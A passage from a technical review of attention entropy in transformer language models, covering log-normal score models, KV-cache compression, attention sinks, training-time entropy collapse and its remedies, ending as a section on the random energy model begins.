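*A Mathematical Theory of Top-$k$ Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (2025) proves that, for independent normal scores, the share of weight above a fixed threshold converges to its theoretical value as the row grows. This result is relevant to methods that save computation by keeping only the top tokens, because if such a method rescales the remaining weights to sum to one, the total variation distance from the original row equals the discarded share.

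For $n = 1{,}024$ and $\sigma = 2$, the entropy is $6.93 - 2 = 4.93$ nats, which corresponds to 139 equally weighted tokens. The top 1% of tokens, or about ten, receive 37% of the attention weight, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) = -2.33$ and $\Phi(2 - 2.33) = \Phi(-0.33) = 0.37$.

| Score spread σ | Entropy at $n = 1{,}024$ (nats) | Effective tokens, $e^H$ | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.81 | 904 | 3% |
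| 1 | 6.43 | 621 | 9% |
| 2 | 4.93 | 139 | 37% |

These are large-$n$ values. In a finite row, the highest scores that contribute to the theoretical averages are often missing, so attention tends to be slightly more spread out. Expanding the entropy to the next order in $1/n$ adds

$$\frac{2\sigma^2e^{\sigma^2} - e^{\sigma^2} + 1}{2n}$$

to the average entropy. The correction is 0.002 nats for $\sigma = 1$ but 0.19 nats for $\sigma = 2$, so 1,024 tokens is a long row in the first case and only a moderately long one in the second.

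### Fixed keys and random future queries

Expected Attention, Devoto and colleagues' method for choosing which stored tokens to discard, uses the same identity. For a fixed key, the score is a weighted sum of the query's entries, so if future queries are normal, the score is normal too. The mean of its exponential is then $e^{m+v/2}$, where $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of that key's score. Each key has its own $m$ and $v$, and $v$ measures how much the key's score varies across queries, whereas σ in the row model measures how much scores vary across tokens for one query.

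To estimate the distribution of future queries, Devoto and colleagues treat the vectors that enter the layer as normal. Multiplying these vectors by the query matrix gives queries that are also normal. For models that rotate queries according to position, they make another approximation by averaging the rotation matrices over the next 512 positions. Because the exponential is convex, averaging the rotations before taking the exponential can only lower the estimate, and it may miss a token that gets a high score at just a few future positions.

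To rank the tokens, the method adds 0.02 to each token's estimated weight and multiplies the sum by the length of the token's value vector. The length matters because a large weight on a tiny value vector barely changes the output. The method drops the tokens with the lowest scores first, and some heads keep more tokens than others.

The table shows Llama 3.1-8B's scores on the Ruler benchmark with texts of about 4,000 tokens. Without compression, the model scored 95.3. TOVA and SnapKV rank tokens by their observed attention weights, KeyDiff compares keys with each other, and DuoAttention requires training.

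| Method | 50% discarded | 75% discarded | 90% discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Attention | 92.2 | 75.9 | 30.6 |
| TOVA | 76.2 | 63.3 | 37.5 |
| SnapKV | 81.8 | 63.2 | 43.4 |
| KeyDiff | 85.5 | 72.9 | 61.1 |
| DuoAttention | 95.3 | 73.2 | 24.5 |

Expected Attention is the best of the training-free methods here except at extreme compression, where KeyDiff scores twice as high. On LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, discarding half the tokens didn't lower Llama 3.1-8B's average score (46.4 before, 47.9 after), but discarding 90% reduced it to 34.0.

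Devoto and colleagues also compressed the key-value cache while models wrote long solutions to math problems from MATH-500. A distilled 7B reasoning model solved 57% of the problems with the full cache, 53% with a quarter of it, and 49% with a twelfth. With StreamingLLM, which keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones, the model solved 41% with a twelfth of the cache.

These results are only indirect evidence that queries are normally distributed, because the method needs a good ranking of tokens rather than accurate weights, and value lengths and per-head budgets also affect the results. Devoto and colleagues also checked the assumption more directly. Queries in Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B had roughly normal histograms, while the vectors entering the layers included a few extreme outliers. On a text of 5,000 tokens, weights estimated from the first 1,000 correlated strongly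 with the actual weights. But the formula assumes that the whole query vector is jointly normal, which a normal-looking histogram does not guarantee.

### Are the scores of trained heads normal?

Entropy and the top-token share depend only on the histogram of scores within a row, and mainly on its upper half. With $\sigma = 2$, about 95% of the weight goes to tokens whose scores are between 0 and 4 standard deviations above the mean. A useful test must therefore measure the fit closely among high scores, and the fit among low scores hardly matters because those tokens get so little weight.

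Anson and colleagues made quantile plots, which compare the sorted scores with those expected from a normal distribution. They used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a single text, the 454-token introduction to Wikipedia's article on New England. They left out the token that marks the beginning of the text because it receives exceptionally high attention. They present the plots as support for their assumption that scores are normally distributed, but report no numerical measure of fit. Their rule for rescaling attention in long contexts is based on this assumption.

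Each plot combines the scores of all heads in a layer, which can hide the shape of individual rows. Suppose half the rows are exactly normal with $\sigma = 1$ and the other half with $\sigma = 3$. The combined scores have an excess kurtosis of 1.9. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are and is zero for a normal distribution, so these scores would fail a test of normality even though the model holds in every row. Rows with various non-normal shapes can also combine into a distribution that looks normal.

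Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, ran formal tests. They hid a sentence containing a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 distractor sentences and asked the model for the code. For every head, they added up the attention weights from the last position to the tokens of each distractor, took the logarithm of each sum and standardised the results.

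| Number of distractor sentences | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis, Gemma-3-4B | 2.70 | 6.57 | 9.12 |
| Excess kurtosis, Llama-3-8B | 2.32 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Average largest value, Gemma-3-4B | 2.31 | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Average largest value, Llama-3-8B | 2.29 | 2.63 | 2.96 |
| Approximation $\sqrt{2\log N}$ | 2.45 | 2.80 | 3.04 |
| Exact expectation for independent normal values | 1.87 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

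For Gemma, the tests rejected normality at every size. The kurtosis is more informative than these rejections, because 100 sentences give 272,000 values, and with that many, even a slight departure from normality would lead to rejection. Gemma's tails are very heavy and get heavier as the context grows, while Llama's are moderately heavy and get lighter.

Ghaffari and colleagues point out that the largest values are mostly close to $\sqrt{2\log N}$, where $N$ is the number of distractors. I find this agreement less reassuring than it looks, because the expression is a limit for very large $N$ and overestimates the maximum at these sizes. Llama's maxima are 17–23% above the exact expectation, as one would expect with heavy upper tails. Ghaffari and colleagues treat independent normal scores as a diagnostic baseline rather than a calibrated model. Their test is also indirect, since the log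 of a sentence's total weight isn't the score of any single token.

The evidence against independent, identically distributed scores is stronger. In the same experiment, independence failed at 100 sentences in both models, and attention depended on a sentence's position regardless of its content. *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention* (Fan and Tan, 2026) includes a simple check on GPT-2 Small. If every position had the same score distribution, any 32 positions chosen in advance would hold about 3% of the weight in a row of 1,024 tokens. Randomly chosen positions did hold 3%, but a window of 32 neighbouring positions held 37%.

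Fan and Tan also found that the top 32 of 1,024 tokens held 80% of the weight on average. The formula gives that share at $\sigma \approx 2.7$, but there the denominator's standard deviation exceeds its mean and the formula is no longer reliable. Part of this concentration probably comes from the first token. If the first token held 57% of the weight in each row, the average that Vig and Belinkov found for GPT-2 Small, the other 31 tokens would need only about half of the remaining weight, which corresponds to $\sigma \approx 2.0$. This calculation is rough because an average over many heads may not match any single head.

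A constant σ also doesn't fit how the concentration of attention weights changes with context length. Under the model, if σ is constant, the same fraction of tokens always holds the same share of the weight. In Fan and Tan's measurements, the top 8 of 64 tokens held 83% of the weight. With σ fitted to that number, the model predicts about 60% for the top 32 of 1,024 tokens, but the measured share was 80%.

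Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, found a similar pattern when they kept only the top-weighted tokens in every head. As they extended the context from 256 to 2,048 tokens, they had to keep more tokens to hold prediction loss within 5% of the full model's loss, but those tokens were a smaller fraction of the context. This is weaker evidence about the weights themselves, because loss depends on more than the weights.

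*Beyond Sparse Weights* (2026) sorts heads into types and finds that Llama models lean towards heads dominated by one token, while Qwen3 and GPT-OSS lean towards heads with dense attention. The log-normal formulas should therefore suit Qwen3 and GPT-OSS better.

### How departures from normality change the predictions

An attention sink, a token that receives a large weight whatever the text, causes the largest error and is the easiest to correct. Suppose the sink has weight $p$ and the other tokens would have entropy $H_{\text{rest}}$ by themselves. The entropy of the full row is

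$$H = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p) + (1-p)\,H_{\text{rest}}.$$

Adding a sink with half the attention weight to the row of 1,024 tokens with $\sigma = 2$ lowers the entropy from 4.93 to 3.16 nats and the effective number of tokens from 139 to 24. The sink's score has to be 8.9 above the mean of the others, or 4.5 standard deviations, which would happen by chance in about one row in 250. Yet the sink raises the standard deviation of the scores only from 2.00 to 2.02. If $\sigma$ is measured with the sink included, the formula predicts an entropy of 4.9 nats, which is 1.7 nats too high. Applying the formula only to the other tokens and then combining the result with the sink gives the correct entropy.

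Heavy tails are harder to correct because they affect many tokens. For scores with skewness $\gamma$ and excess kurtosis $\kappa$, expanding the log of the average exponentiated score gives

$$H \approx \log n - \frac{\sigma^2}{2} - \frac{\gamma\sigma^3}{3} - \frac{\kappa\sigma^4}{8} - \cdots$$

The formula $\log n - \sigma^2/2$ gives the first terms of this series, and for normal scores all later terms are zero. With $\sigma = 1$, an excess kurtosis of 0.9 lowers the entropy by 0.11 nats, which hardly matters. With $\sigma = 2$, the same kurtosis gives a term of 1.8 nats. The omitted terms also matter at that size, so the formula is unreliable and adding the kurtosis term isn't enough to correct it. A positive skew, with more very high scores than very low ones, also concentrates attention, while a negative skew spreads it out.

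If the chance of a very high score fell only as a power of the score, the average exponentiated score would be infinite, and the derivation would fail even for long rows. *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (2026) looked for this pattern in a trained model whose attention discards scores below a threshold. The raw scores were not exactly normal, but the frequency of large values fell roughly as it does for a normal distribution. This supports the log-normal model as an approximation, though the result comes from a modified form of attention.

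The effect of dependence between scores varies with its form. A shift shared by all scores in a row doesn't change the weights, because softmax cancels it. If similar tokens get similar scores, as Giorlandino and Goldt's model of untrained heads predicts, the row contains fewer independent values than tokens. If 1,024 tokens fall into groups of four with identical scores, the row has only 256 independent values, and the relative standard deviation of the softmax denominator doubles from 23% to 46%. The limiting formulas stay the same, but the context must be four times as long for them to be equally accurate.

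Dependence on position can change the histogram of scores. If a head scores nearby tokens 4 higher on average than distant ones, the row's scores are a mixture of two normal distributions, which no single σ describes. One can still apply the model to each group separately, and the weight divides between the groups in proportion to their softmax denominators.

### What bounded norms guarantee

Some limits on concentration hold without any assumption about the shape or independence of the scores. If the vectors entering a head have length at most $\gamma$, and the query and key matrices stretch a vector by at most a factor $C$, no score can exceed

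$$B = \frac{\gamma^2 C^2}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

in absolute value. Fan and Tan use this bound to show that the scores are sub-Gaussian, which means that their tails are no heavier than those of some normal distribution.

The bound also limits the entropy. Nahshan and colleagues show that when the temperature $1/\beta$ changes, the entropy changes at a rate proportional to the weighted variance of the scores. In terms of the inverse temperature, $dH/d\beta = -\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_\beta(s)$, where the variance uses the attention weights at that $\beta$. The entropy is $\log n$ at $\beta = 0$. Numbers between $-B$ and $B$ have a variance of at most $B^2$, so integrating up to $\beta = 1$ gives

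$$H \ge \log n - \frac{B^2}{2}.$$

This is the log-normal formula with the largest possible score in place of the score spread. It holds for every row, including rows with sinks and strongly dependent scores.

In practice, $B$ is usually too large for the bound to be useful. Fan and Tan measured typical values of $\gamma = 1$ and $C = 2$ in BERT, a text encoder with $d_k = 64$. Those values give $B = 0.5$, so every row would have to be within 0.125 nats of the maximum entropy. But their $\gamma$ is the length of word embeddings, and the inputs to BERT's attention heads have already passed through LayerNorm. LayerNorm gives a vector with 768 entries a length of about 28 before it applies the learned scale and offset. With $\gamma = 28$, $B$ is nearly 400 and the entropy bound is far below zero.

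Some newer models normalise queries and keys directly. If each query and key has length $\sqrt{d_k}$, a head with $d_k = 64$ has scores between −8 and 8. One token with a score of 8 could still receive more than half the attention weight, even if 8 million other tokens each had a score of −8.

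## What determines the entropy of an attention head

The log-normal formula gives the entropy of a long row only if its scores are approximately normal. The identity used above to bound the entropy is exact even for rows with attention sinks, heavy tails or strong positional effects. It also shows how much the entropy depends on the length of the query vectors, the position of the tokens and the size of the context.

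### How entropy responds to the scores

Take a row with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and multiply them all by an inverse temperature $\beta$ before the softmax. The weights are $a_j = e^{\beta s_j}/Z(\beta)$. Write $\langle s\rangle = \sum_j a_j s_j$ for the weighted average score, so that the entropy is

$$H = \log Z(\beta) - \beta\langle s\rangle .$$

The derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to $\beta$ is $\langle s\rangle$. Each weight changes at the rate $a_j(s_j - \langle s\rangle)$, so the average score changes at the rate

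$$\sum_j a_j (s_j - \langle s\rangle)s_j = \sum_j a_j s_j^2 - \langle s\rangle^2 = \mathrm{Var}_a(s),$$

which is the variance of the scores when each token counts in proportion to its weight. The product rule then gives

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = \langle s\rangle - \langle s\rangle - \beta\,\mathrm{Var}_a(s) = -\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_a(s).$$

A variance is never negative, so raising $\beta$ never raises the entropy. For the scores 2, 1, 0 and 0, the weighted variance at $\beta = 1$ is 0.58. Raising $\beta$ to 1.1 should lower the entropy by about 0.058 nats. Calculated directly, the entropy falls by 0.059, from 1.049 to 0.990.

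The entropy changes slowly near $\beta = 0$, because the factor $\beta$ is small, and at very large $\beta$, because one token has nearly all the weight and the variance is therefore small. Alswaidan and Varner find that it changes fastest in between, where $\mathrm{Var}_a(s) = -\beta\mu_3$ and $\mu_3$ is the third central moment of the scores under the same weights. In the four-token example, this point is at $\beta \approx 1.2$. For random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, they estimate that it is at a $\beta$ of order $\sqrt d$. In their test with 16 vectors in 64 dimensions, where $\sqrt d = 8$, the transition was centred on $\beta$ values of 5 to 10.

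The same calculation works for changes that affect tokens unequally. If a small amount $\delta_j$ is added to each final score $\beta s_j$, the entropy changes by approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\mathrm{Cov}_a(\beta s, \delta).$$

Raising scores that are already high lowers the entropy, and raising low ones increases it.

The identity is exact for one head with fixed inputs. Changing the temperature in every head at once also changes the inputs to later layers, and so changes their scores. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) raised the temperature $1/\beta$ in every head of trained language models. The models' next-token predictions became less certain, and their errors grew much faster on words that carried facts than on grammatical words such as "is" and "the". Factual recall therefore seems to depend more on sharp attention than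 predicting grammatical words does.

### Which factors matter most

A score depends on the lengths of the query and key and on the angle $\theta_j$ between them. Some models also add a positional bias $b_j$:

$$s_j = \frac{|q|\,|k_j|\cos\theta_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + b_j .$$

Without a positional bias, if all keys have the same length and make the same angle with the query, every score is equal and the entropy is $\log n$, however long the vectors are. The entropy can be lower only if the keys differ in length or in their angle with the query. A longer query only magnifies the score differences that result.

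Lengthening the query, or all the keys by the same factor, has the same effect as increasing $\beta$ because it multiplies every content score in the row. Lengthening a single key changes only that token's score, which rises if the key points toward the query and falls, reducing the token's weight, if it points away.

The identity implies that making the query vector 1% longer lowers the entropy by 0.01 times the weighted variance of the final scores. Adding 1% more tokens to the context raises the entropy by 0.01 if the distribution of scores stays the same. The scale of the scores therefore matters more than the number of tokens only when this variance is above 1. For normal scores with $\sigma = 2$, making the query vector 10% longer lowers the entropy by 0.42 nats, while adding 10% more tokens raises it by 0.10. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the longer query vector lowers the entropy by only 0.03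 nats.

A new token raises the entropy only if its share of the weight is below a threshold. For small shares, the threshold is about $e^{1-H}$, or 2.7 divided by the effective number of tokens. In a row of 1,000 equally weighted tokens, it is about 0.27%. A new token with a larger share takes enough weight from the others to make the row more concentrated.

Positional bias can limit the entropy however long the context gets. Suppose a head subtracts 0.1 from a token's score for each position of distance, and the content scores are all equal. The weights then fall by about 10% per position, and the entropy levels off at 3.3 nats, or 27 effective tokens, whether the context has 1,000 tokens or a million. Models that rotate their queries and keys encode position in the angle between them, so the effects of alignment and position are harder to separate.

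Very low entropy requires a wide range of scores. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) proves that if one of $n$ tokens has a share of at least $1-\varepsilon$, the highest and lowest scores must differ by at least

$$\log\frac{(n-1)(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For one token among 1,000 to hold 90% of the attention weight, its logit must be about 9.1 higher than the others, assuming the others are equal. Heads in trained models routinely reach such gaps, mostly because of one particular token.

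### Attention sinks

The attention sink is usually the first token, often a special marker that software puts at the start of every text. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* that punctuation and words such as "and" and "of" can also be sinks.

The usual explanation for attention sinks is that softmax weights must sum to one, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant. Sink tokens tend to have value vectors close to zero, so a head that gives nearly all its weight to one has an output close to zero. The first token suits this role because every later position can attend to it. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, add that the start marker has no meaning of its own and is the same in every text. They call heads that rely on it "dumping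 grounds" for surplus attention.

*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) discusses this explanation alongside another, that sinks keep token representations from becoming too similar. The two are hard to tell apart because a head with almost no output also mixes almost nothing into the other tokens. The paper finds that gradient-based training tends to push softmax outputs towards low entropy. This may be because, under Litman's update rule, a token's score changes in proportion to its current weight, so a useful token that already has more weight than the others can quickly gain even more.

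Sok and colleagues measure sinks by the average weight that all positions give to the start marker. In Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, the heads with high averages cluster in the deeper layers, although Llama also has some in its early layers. These heads keep attending to the marker as the context grows. Removing any one of them barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

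Removing many sink heads at once had mixed results. Pruning Gemma-3-4B at a ratio of 12.5%, starting with the strongest sink heads, lowered its average accuracy on eight tasks from 0.648 to 0.641. At a ratio of 25%, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 0.673 to 0.631, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.71 to 20.55. At least some of these heads are therefore more than a "dumping ground". Deleting the marker can also do substantial damage, because the model has learned to rely on it.

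Sandoval-Segura and colleagues looked for inactive heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families. On average, they could set the outputs of more than 12% of heads to zero and keep MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. They chose the heads separately for each input, which matters because a head can be inactive on one kind of text and useful on another, as earlier work found for Wikipedia articles and computer code. For 8 of the 14 models, the best guide to inactivity was the length of a head's output vector relative to other heads in its layer. It was a better guide than the weight on the first token partly because a head can also be inactive when it spreads its attention over several tokens with tiny value vectors.

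Sinks make entropy easy to misread. Suppose a head gives 80% of its weight to the first token and spreads the other 20% evenly over 1,000 tokens. The choice between the sink and the rest contributes 0.50 nats, and the spread within the rest contributes a fifth of $\log 1{,}000$:

$$H = 0.50 + 0.2 \times 6.91 = 1.88 \text{ nats}.$$

This corresponds to 6.6 effective tokens, but no group of six or seven tokens has a special role, because attention outside the sink is spread evenly. If the remaining 20% all went to one token instead, the entropy would be 0.50 nats. The entropy therefore differs by only 1.38 nats between perfectly diffuse and perfectly focused attention, compared with 6.91 in a head without a sink.

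The entropy of this head is also very sensitive to scale. The sink's score exceeds the others by $\log 4{,}000 = 8.3$, so the attention-weighted variance of the scores is $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 8.3^2 \approx 11$. Making the query vector 1% longer lowers the entropy by 0.11 nats and the effective number of tokens from 6.6 to 5.9. Attention outside the sink is still uniform, so this drop doesn't mean that the head has become more selective about content. Reporting the sink's weight separately from the entropy of attention over the other tokens avoids this misreading.

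Some newer designs give a head another way to switch off. Sok and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by Miller to add a constant to the softmax denominator. In a learned version, each head has its own sink score $b$:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_l e^{s_l}} .$$

This is the same as adding an imaginary token whose value vector is zero. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, learn such a score for every head. The weights on real tokens sum to less than one, so their entropy is ambiguous. If the learned sink takes the 80% in the example above, summing $-a_j\log a_j$ over the real tokens gives 1.70. Counting the imaginary token gives 1.88, and rescaling the real weights to sum to one gives 6.91.

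An output gate multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, also from 2025, uses one. When the gate is at 0, the head contributes nothing regardless of its attention row, so training is less likely to produce a sink. But the gate does not change the row directly, so adding one to a trained model would leave its sinks in place.

If the sum-to-one rule causes sinks, relaxing it should spread attention out. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) reports this effect. Its relaxed form of attention had higher entropy in most layers than the standard model or a variant with a dedicated sink, with the largest gains in the deeper layers. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because higher entropy could come from a weaker sink or from more diffuse attention to the other tokens.

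### Entropy collapse during training

Training can also drive the attention entropy of whole layers towards zero. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, tracked attention entropy in models for images, speech, translation and text. Sharp falls in entropy coincided with jumps in the training loss. When they doubled the learning rate of a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, its attention entropy fell to nearly zero and training diverged.

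Researchers tested whether low entropy causes unstable training by abruptly multiplying all the attention scores of a vision transformer by ten. They did this at epoch 10 in one run, while the learning rate was still warming up, and at epoch 50 in another. The early change sent the entropy of the first layer close to zero and made training unstable. After the later change, the model recovered but ended with lower accuracy than an undisturbed one. Only the early change pushed the curvature of the loss above the level at which gradient descent becomes unstable.

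The experiment shows that a sudden rise in score scale can destabilise training, but it does not isolate the effect of entropy, because multiplying the scores by ten also multiplies the gradients that pass back through them. Zhai and colleagues leave open whether entropy collapse causes instability. Hong and Lee (2025), in *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse and Instability in Transformers*, propose a mechanism in which softmax reacts strongly to the variance of the scores, and concentrated rows increase the norm of the attention matrix, which makes gradients explode. Rank collapse, the opposite failure, makes the gradients of queries and keys vanish.

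Zhai and colleagues also prove a lower bound on entropy. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Let $B$ be the spectral norm of the query–key product $W_K W_Q^\top$ times that of $XX^\top$, where the rows of $X$ are the vectors entering the head. The scores in any row, taken as one vector, then have length at most $B$. For $n$ tokens,

$$H \ge \log\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr) + \frac{(n-1)\,r\,g}{1+(n-1)r}, \qquad g = B\sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}}, \quad r = e^{-g}.$$

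The right-hand side is the entropy of a row in which one token's score is $g$ higher than the others, which are all equal, as in the sink head above. Among rows whose scores have a given length, this one has the lowest entropy.

For 1,000 tokens, the bound is 6.40 nats at $B = 5$, 0.48 at $B = 10$ and 0.005 at $B = 15$, so modest growth in the matrices is enough to make collapse possible. In practice $B$ is usually far larger. If each of 1,000 input vectors has 768 entries and a squared length of 768, the spectral norm of $XX^\top$ is at least 1,000. Even with the division by $\sqrt{64}$, $B$ stays under 10 only if the spectral norm of the query–key product is below 0.08. The bound explains how entropy can collapse abruptly, but it cannot be used to predict which heads' entropy will collapse.

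Their remedy, σReparam, replaces each parameter matrix $W$ with

$$\widehat W = \frac{\gamma}{\|W\|_2}\,W,$$

where $\|W\|_2$ is the spectral norm and $\gamma$ is a learned number that starts at 1. The matrix can still grow, but only through $\gamma$, whose updates do not become larger in wider networks. Fixing the norm without a learned $\gamma$ also kept training stable, but accuracy on ImageNet fell to 69.8%, compared with 82.2% for σReparam.

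Training a vision transformer with the standard method diverged in seven of the eight settings tested, while training with σReparam converged in all eight, even without LayerNorm before each layer. The table shows how many of three translation runs failed at each depth. Post-LN applies LayerNorm after each layer, and DeepNorm also rescales the connections between layers.

| Encoder and decoder layers | Post-LN | Post-LN with σReparam | DeepNorm | DeepNorm with σReparam |
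|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 each | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 each | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 each | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

σReparam's stability came with a lower BLEU score. With 50 layers, DeepNorm scored 29.2 alone and 28.3 with σReparam. The three failures at 100 layers show that controlling the matrices is not always enough to keep training stable.

Query–key normalisation, which Qwen3, Gemma 3 and many other newer models use, removes the lengths of queries and keys as a cause of collapse, leaving the angle between them and a learned gain as possible causes. If the vectors have length $\sqrt{d_k}$ and random directions, the spread of the scores equals the gain. With 64 dimensions and a gain of 1, a key perfectly aligned with the query gets about 64% of the weight among 1,000 random keys. With a gain of 2, it gets 99.9%. A head can therefore still drift towards low entropy, although normalisation slows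 the drift.

*Neural Dimensional Analysis* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) uses one learned gain per head and takes a score variance of 1 as the healthy reference value. Its models trained stably over a sixteenfold range of learning rates. They also normalised the vectors that pass between layers, so the attention design accounts for only part of this stability.

Score clipping is a looser control. Gemma 2 replaced each score $s$ with $50\tanh(s/50)$, which keeps it between −50 and 50. When training Kimi K2, Moonshot AI shrank a head's query and key matrices whenever its largest score passed 100. These limits prevent runaway scores but still allow very low entropy, since a token that scores 9.1 higher than each of 999 others gets 90% of the weight. Allowing low entropy is useful because a head that attends only to the previous token has an entropy near zero and may be working well.

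### Entropy across the layers

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Growing Transformer*, measured attention entropy by layer in Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA3.2-1B on 11 tasks. They divided the entropy of the last token's attention row by $\log n$ and averaged the result over the heads in each layer. In all three models, entropy falls sharply in the first layers, rises gradually and then declines in the middle layers, and rises again near the end before a final drop.

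They call this three-phase profile universal and attribute it to the architecture. Three small models from two families are weak evidence that it is universal. The evidence for architecture is that the two Qwen3 models have the same numbers of layers and heads and nearly identical patterns across individual heads, while LLaMA3.2-1B differs in both respects. But the Qwen3 models also come from the same developer and probably share much of their training data, so architecture is not the only possible cause.

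Sok and colleagues found strong sinks in deep layers, which should lower entropy there, but Chen and colleagues found that entropy rises in late layers. The studies used different models, and Sok and colleagues averaged over all query positions instead of taking only the last. A few diffuse heads could also raise a layer's average entropy while most of its heads attend to a sink.

Studies agree more about the early layers. Chen and colleagues trained a 573-million-parameter model and found that every head in the first layer stayed close to maximum entropy throughout training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also found that diffuse heads tend to be in early layers. Because those layers are important, they chose not to class such heads as inactive.

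Chen and colleagues tested the importance of high-entropy heads by switching off four of them in Qwen3-0.6B. The score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 27 to 5, and MMLU accuracy fell from 50.5 to 18. Switching off three low-entropy heads gave 25 on MATH-500 and 46 on MMLU, while four random sets of heads gave 20 to 25 on MATH-500 and 45.5 to 50.5 on MMLU. Three of the four high-entropy heads were in layer 1 and the other was in layer 2, but the random sets included only one layer-1 head in total. The damage could therefore come from losing much of layer 1 rather than from losing high-entropy heads.

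In the 573-million-parameter model that Chen and colleagues trained, entropy fell in most layers during training, and heads in deep layers diverged from one another sooner than heads in shallow layers. Chen and colleagues treat this as natural maturation and add computation to the deep layers first. *Learning Less Is More* treats early specialisation in the upper layers as harmful and recommends slower learning for the query and key matrices in those layers. It finds that gated feed-forward networks also keep scores lower and entropy higher early in training. Both views could be right, since deep layers may normally specialise first but still do so too fast.

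The rest of the network also affects the entropy of attention heads. Jha and Reagen (2024), in *ReLU's Revival*, trained GPT-2 models on Python code with and without LayerNorm. In the standard models, about 90% of heads had entropies between a quarter and three quarters of the highest value observed. Without LayerNorm, 58% of heads had entropies above three quarters of the highest value if the feed-forward networks used GELU, a smooth activation function, but only 23% did if they used ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Most of the heads with near-maximal entropy were in early layers. Without LayerNorm, perplexity was 3.20 with GELU and 2.94 with ReLU, compared with 2.69 for the standard GELU model.

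Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Attention for Private LLMs*, also removed the activation function. This left 45% of heads with entropy in the top quarter of the range, many of them in early layers, and a third with very low entropy, mostly in deep layers. Training failed with numerical errors. Normalising the feed-forward matrices prevented the entropy collapse in deep layers and worked better than normalising the attention matrices. Entropy depends on query and key vectors, whose size depends on everything that earlier layers have added.

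### Choosing an entropy measure

Researchers use several versions of attention entropy, which can rank the same heads differently. Raw entropy uses the whole row, and length-normalised entropy divides the raw entropy by $\log n$. Top-$k$ entropy keeps only the $k$ largest weights and rescales them to sum to one. Fixed-window entropy keeps and rescales the weights at a fixed set of positions, which in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* are the first 256.

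The table compares the sink head from above with a local head, which spreads 99.9% of its weight evenly over the five most recent tokens and the remaining 0.1% evenly over the others.

| Measure | Sink head, 1,001 tokens | Local head, 1,001 tokens | Local head, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw entropy | 1.88 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Length-normalised | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Top-10 | 0.02 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
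| First 256 positions | 0.56 | 5.55 | 1.62 |
| Without the first token | 6.91 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

In the long context, the sink head has higher raw entropy than the local head but far lower top-10 entropy, because the top-10 measure discards nearly all of the sink head's tail. Length normalisation cannot reverse the order of two rows with the same number of visible tokens, but it does reverse the order when the local head has only 100 visible tokens, even though that head still attends to five of them. The fixed window covers only the first 256 positions, which include none of the five important tokens, so rescaling turns the negligible weight left in the window into a perfectly uniform row.

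Averaging over query positions introduces another length effect, because early positions can attend to only a few tokens. In a context of 128 tokens, a head that always attends uniformly has an average raw entropy of 3.88 nats, below $\log 128 = 4.85$. Measuring entropy only at the last position avoids this, but one position may not represent the whole pattern.

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* sorted the tokens in a model's answers by the entropy of the model's attention when producing them. Under every definition of entropy it tried, low-entropy tokens drew on fewer positions than high-entropy ones. The distance to those positions was less consistent. Under length-normalised entropy, low-entropy tokens sometimes drew on slightly more distant text than high-entropy ones, so low entropy does not show that attention is local.

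## When a few tokens take most of the attention

A head can have low entropy because it has learned to pick out particular tokens, but random scores can also produce low entropy. If the scores are spread widely enough, the exponentials of the few highest add up to more than all the others combined. In this regime, called condensation, a bounded number of tokens holds a fixed share of the weight however long the context is. The log-normal formulas fail there, and a model from the physics of disordered magnets shows where condensation begins.

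### The random energy model

If each of $N$ atoms in a magnet can point up or down, the magnet has $2^N$ configurations, each with its own energy. A spin glass is a magnet whose atoms interact in a disordered way, and its energies depend on one another in complicated ways. *The Random Energy Model* (Derrida, 1980) replaced these energies with $2^N$ independent draws from a normal distribution whose variance is proportional to $N$, which made the model exactly solvable.

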